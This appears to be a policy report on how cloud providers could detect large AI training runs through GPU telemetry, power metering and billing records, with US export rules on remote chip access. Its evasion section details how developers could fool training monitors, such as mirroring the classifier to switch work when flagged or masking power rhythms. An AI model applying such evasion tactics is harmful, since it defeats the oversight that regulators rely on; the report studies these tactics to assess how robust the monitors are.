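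Researchers have considered numerical precision, the number of bits a program uses to store each number, as a more decisive sign of training, because developers often assume that training needs more precision than inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rejects this sign as unreliable because the company Inflection AI used 8-bit numbers in a large training run.

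Changes to a model's parameters in memory are a more promising signal, because training keeps rewriting the parameters and ordinary inference does not. The check would resemble Google's scan for mining constants. The provider would only need evidence that the parameters were changing, not their values. But Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that no provider could yet do this, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that developing the check could take up to three years.

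A meter on a data center's electricity supply could provide a separate check. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether such a meter could reveal training. In a large run the machines work in step, so their combined power draw rises and falls with each round of training. The length of a round drifts over time, and the paper's method tracks the changing rhythm through the noise. When the operator claimed to be running inference but made no other attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

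Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, so the result still needs to be tested in a working data center. A meter for a whole building also cannot show which of many tenants is training, so it would be most useful where one developer occupies the building. Its readings are only partly independent of those from the GPUs, because another kind of job with a strong, regular rhythm might look like training in both.

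A willing developer could also, in principle, use the chip itself to prove that a training run stayed below a certain size. Some processors and AI chips, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which the chip can certify which program it is running without exposing the program's data. Heim and colleagues consider the approach promising but not yet validated in commercial use. It also depends on cooperation, which a developer might offer if the law required it, but a miner would have no reason to.

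### The provider's interests

Cloud providers pay for mining detection because it protects their revenue. But AI developers are among their most valuable customers. Providers have no financial reason to detect training runs unless a government requires it, and a wrongful accusation could cost a provider a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Rahman and Tajdari therefore expect a provider to choose a stricter threshold than a regulator would, so that the detector rarely flags a legitimate customer. With mining, one company sets the threshold and bears most of the consequences.

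The conflict is worse when the provider has a stake in the developer. Google trains its own models in its own data centers, and in 2024 Microsoft was closely tied to OpenAI and Amazon to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from faster progress. They recommend spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly licenses that a provider could lose. A company that runs its own data center has no independent provider to observe it.

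Monitoring AI training could give a cloud provider sensitive information about a competitor. In *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, Fist asks whether a French AI laboratory would want its American cloud provider, often a competitor, to know what kinds of models it is developing. Information about a miner has no such value to Google or Amazon, except to help them detect other miners.

A legal duty can lead providers to monitor customers even when they have no commercial motive to do so. Providers already have obligations to detect and report images of child sexual abuse, for example. But the history of banking suggests that a duty without penalties may achieve little. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985,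 but customers also became more evasive. Compliance can also be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $40.7 billion for US financial institutions in 2022, although a scheme for a few large AI customers would cost far less.

### Consent to monitoring

Customers who enroll in Google's mining scan accept the intrusion because they could be victims of cryptojacking, and they can switch the scan off. A rule about AI training could not rely on an optional scan, since a developer who wanted to avoid reporting would decline it. The closest parallel to AI training is mining that violates the provider's terms of service, because the person under suspicion controls the machine. Cryptojacking is a weaker parallel because the customer is the victim, and an intruder is unlikely to keep tens of thousands of stolen GPUs for three months without the owner noticing.

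Providers also could not simply read developers' memory. Heim and colleagues describe direct access to customers' code and data as unacceptable. Providers' terms generally forbid it without the customer's permission, except when needed to keep the provider's systems running or obey a legal order. Customers can also block it by using Confidential VMs. The most intrusive mining detectors are therefore a poor precedent for classifying AI training.

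Content-agnostic readings raise fewer objections, but they may be harder to get for AI work. A provider can rent out a bare-metal server, a whole physical machine on which the customer controls all the software. The provider then has no hypervisor from which to read the GPUs, and Heim and colleagues note that it becomes difficult to measure how busy the chips are. The provider still controls the network between the machines and can measure their electricity use from outside.

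Providers can get permission to monitor more easily from a few large customers than from millions of small ones. A provider could make monitoring a condition of renting any cluster large enough for a frontier training run, which would leave most customers unaffected. The contract could state what the provider will record, how long it will keep the records and who may see them.

Reusing security data would be more delicate. AI companies have good reason to let a provider look for miners on their GPUs, as the attacks on Ray clusters showed. If the provider used the same readings to report their training to a government, they might switch the protection off. Heim and colleagues also warn that privacy law limits how providers can use personal data beyond the purposes for which they have a legal basis. Readings of power and memory use are mostly not personal data, but the account records that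 link them to a customer may be.

### What evasion costs a developer

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested classification under deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later. Over five rounds, they invented disguises for training and then retrained their classifier to recognize them. They tried 20 families of disguise, including running the GPU more slowly, using less memory, imitating mining and mixing training with inference.

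The final classifier did well against disguises it had not seen before, unless the evader had inside information. It missed an average of 6.2 percent of attempts across 14 ways of hiding training on a single GPU, and at most 0.4 percent of attempts that used several GPUs.

In the last round, the evader had access to the previous classifier's inner workings. One tactic was to run a copy of that classifier alongside the training and switch to other work whenever the copy's estimated likelihood that the GPU was training rose too high. Such tactics escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. Retraining on them restored detection to 100 percent, but in the same round, unfamiliar attacks cut detection to between 43 and 87 percent.

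Rahman and Tajdari compare that last round to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. A skilled developer may not need to steal it, because they could rent the same GPU models, record the same readings, build an approximate copy and test disguises in private, as the developers who defeated NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate limiter did. An AI laboratory has far more money and expertise than most miners, and more to gain from a hidden run.

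A developer disguising an AI training run has far more to lose than an intruder mining cryptocurrency, because the developer pays for its computing. At an invented price of $2 per chip-hour, a 90-day run on 38,000 chips would cost about $164 million. If disguising the run required 50 percent more chip-hours, that would add about $82 million, and the delay could let a competitor take the lead.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways to disguise training from their power meter, and only one worked. It varied the amount of work in each round of training so much that the rhythm in the power draw disappeared. The chips stayed fully busy, but the model learned less from each operation, so in small-scale tests training needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. If those figures held for the $164 million run, which nobody has shown, hiding it would raise the total cost to between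 roughly $320 million and $600 million.

Wasted compute also shows up in billing records. A customer whose training run needs twice as many chip-hours must rent more chips or rent them for longer, and either brings the order closer to the size at which the provider starts asking questions. Throttling a miner, by contrast, leaves the bill unchanged.

Hiding training among inference may cost some developers less than it seems. Rahman and Tajdari mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference, and they argue that this would be uneconomic at frontier scale. That is true for a developer who has to invent the extra work, but a company with millions of users already has real inference to run, and the users pay for it. Miners did something similar when they used the capacity held back by the Lite Hash Rate limiter to mine a second currency. The company would still have to spread its training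 over many more GPUs or wait much longer for the result, and in Rahman and Tajdari's tests the classifier detected nearly all diluted training that used several GPUs.

The consequences of being caught also differ. A suspended miner can open another account under a false name, but a well-known AI company cannot, and it might lose its computing supply and face legal penalties at the same time. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators compare the penalty with what a developer would gain by hiding. A shell company set up for a single run would have less to lose. Fist notes that anyone who can afford a frontier run can also afford forged documents and front companies.

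### Two hundred customers instead of a million machines

The main statistical obstacle to detecting mining is that miners are rare among a provider's machines, so many of the machines a detector flags are not mining. Training runs large enough to matter are also rare, but a provider can find the candidates from its billing records before it uses a classifier. As Fist points out, a customer with 20,000 H100s on a high-speed network is unlikely to be hosting a blog.

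Suppose a provider has 200 customers with clusters large enough for a reportable training run, and 20 of them are doing one. These numbers are invented, because no provider publishes such a count. Rahman and Tajdari report a recall of 98.9 percent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent. At those rates, the provider would correctly flag about 20 customers and wrongly flag about 5.5 of the other 180, for a precision of about 78 percent.

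The table shows how the result changes if fewer of the 200 are training.

| Customers training | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.8 | 5.5 | 78% |
| 5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 45% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 14% |

Even in the last row, the provider has only about seven customers to check and could call them all in a day. The hypothetical mining provider with a million machines had almost 22,000 false alarms, despite a lower false-positive rate of 2.2 percent. AI training is much easier to review by hand than mining because there are far fewer candidates.

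These figures are based on one classification per customer, but the false-positive rate applies to each 30-second window. Ninety days contain 259,200 non-overlapping windows, so one GPU that never ran training would produce about 7,900 false flags. If one flagged window were enough to accuse a customer, the provider would accuse all 180 innocent customers on the first day.

The provider therefore has to combine windows. It could flag a GPU only if more than half of a day's 2,880 windows look like training. A GPU not used for training would average about 88 such windows, and a training GPU about 2,848. If the errors were scattered at random, a GPU not used for training would almost never reach the threshold of 1,440.

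Combining windows helps much less if the errors come mostly from a few customers whose software resembles training. If such customers accounted for the entire 3.06 percent, the provider would still have 5.5 false flags. The true number after combining is probably between zero and 5.5, or higher if real customers' work is harder to classify than the test workloads.

Kimpson and colleagues give direct evidence that longer observation helps against disguise. The strongest version of the one successful disguise strategy hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, their detection method still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. But a provider that applied a test with that false-alarm rate to 180 innocent customers every day for 90 days would expect about 16 false alarms.

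Individual errors also matter more than they do in mining detection. Missing one miner in a hundred costs a provider little. If only one of the 200 customers is secretly training a dangerous model, missing that customer defeats the purpose of the scheme, and a classifier is more likely to miss a developer who is hiding than its average recall implies. A false alarm that leads to a government report is also more serious than one a customer can clear up with an email.

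### What US rules have asked of providers

The US government has tried to give cloud providers duties of this kind. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring US providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and to make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model usable in cyberattacks, according to EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*.

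A report would have been due within 15 days. According to Lawfare, it would have included the expected computing power, the start and completion dates, information about the model, and the customer's security practices. The government could also have ordered providers to cut off customers or whole countries linked to malicious cyber activity.

The proposal asked for information that providers may be unable to see. Fist pointed out that its only technical threshold for a reportable model was "at least tens of billions of parameters". A provider can count chip-hours, but it cannot count a customer's parameters without looking inside the machine. It also cannot tell from billing records whether the finished model would help an attacker. Fist considered the billing data informative but thought providers would need more detailed checks to avoid false positives and missed runs. He urged the Commerce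 Department to clarify whether the compute thresholds in Executive Order 14110 would apply.

Industry had objected to the wider plan even before the proposal appeared. Heim and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president on behalf of industry. The committee argued that identifying every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks, raise privacy problems and make US providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues' own proposal avoids much of this criticism because it covers only the few customers who rent enough hardware for frontier AI.

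The Commerce Department accepted comments on the proposed rule until April 29, 2024. The part on AI training lost its basis in January 2025, when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. It is unclear whether the department completed or formally withdrew the rule.

A different rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, restricts exports of advanced AI chips to data centers that rent computing power to companies based in, or ultimately owned by a parent based in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide such a company with more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". Data centers that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license, and BIS is accepting comments until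 January 18, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 such chips. At full speed, they would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The new rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than those who would have had to report under Executive Order 14110.

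The rule also depends mainly on who the customer is and how much computing power it can use, and a provider can establish both without a workload classifier. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask whether a foreign data center's customers include restricted companies, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Katten adds that if a data center withholds this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that operators may need to learn about their customers' customers, because the rule covers services sold through intermediaries.

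The kind of work matters in two situations. The rule covers customers who train models for restricted companies, even if the customer is based elsewhere. A classifier could show that the customer was training a model, but not for whom. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, as long as someone reports the use of the exemption to BIS, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Recommenders also need training, so a detector that only separates training from inference could not check whether a customer's model qualifies. The provider would need to distinguish recommenders from other models.

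The threshold counts linked data centers together, which makes it harder to stay under it by spreading chips among connected sites. It seems a customer could still stay under it by renting from several unconnected providers, and a compute threshold for training has the same weakness.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted whether it already had that authority.
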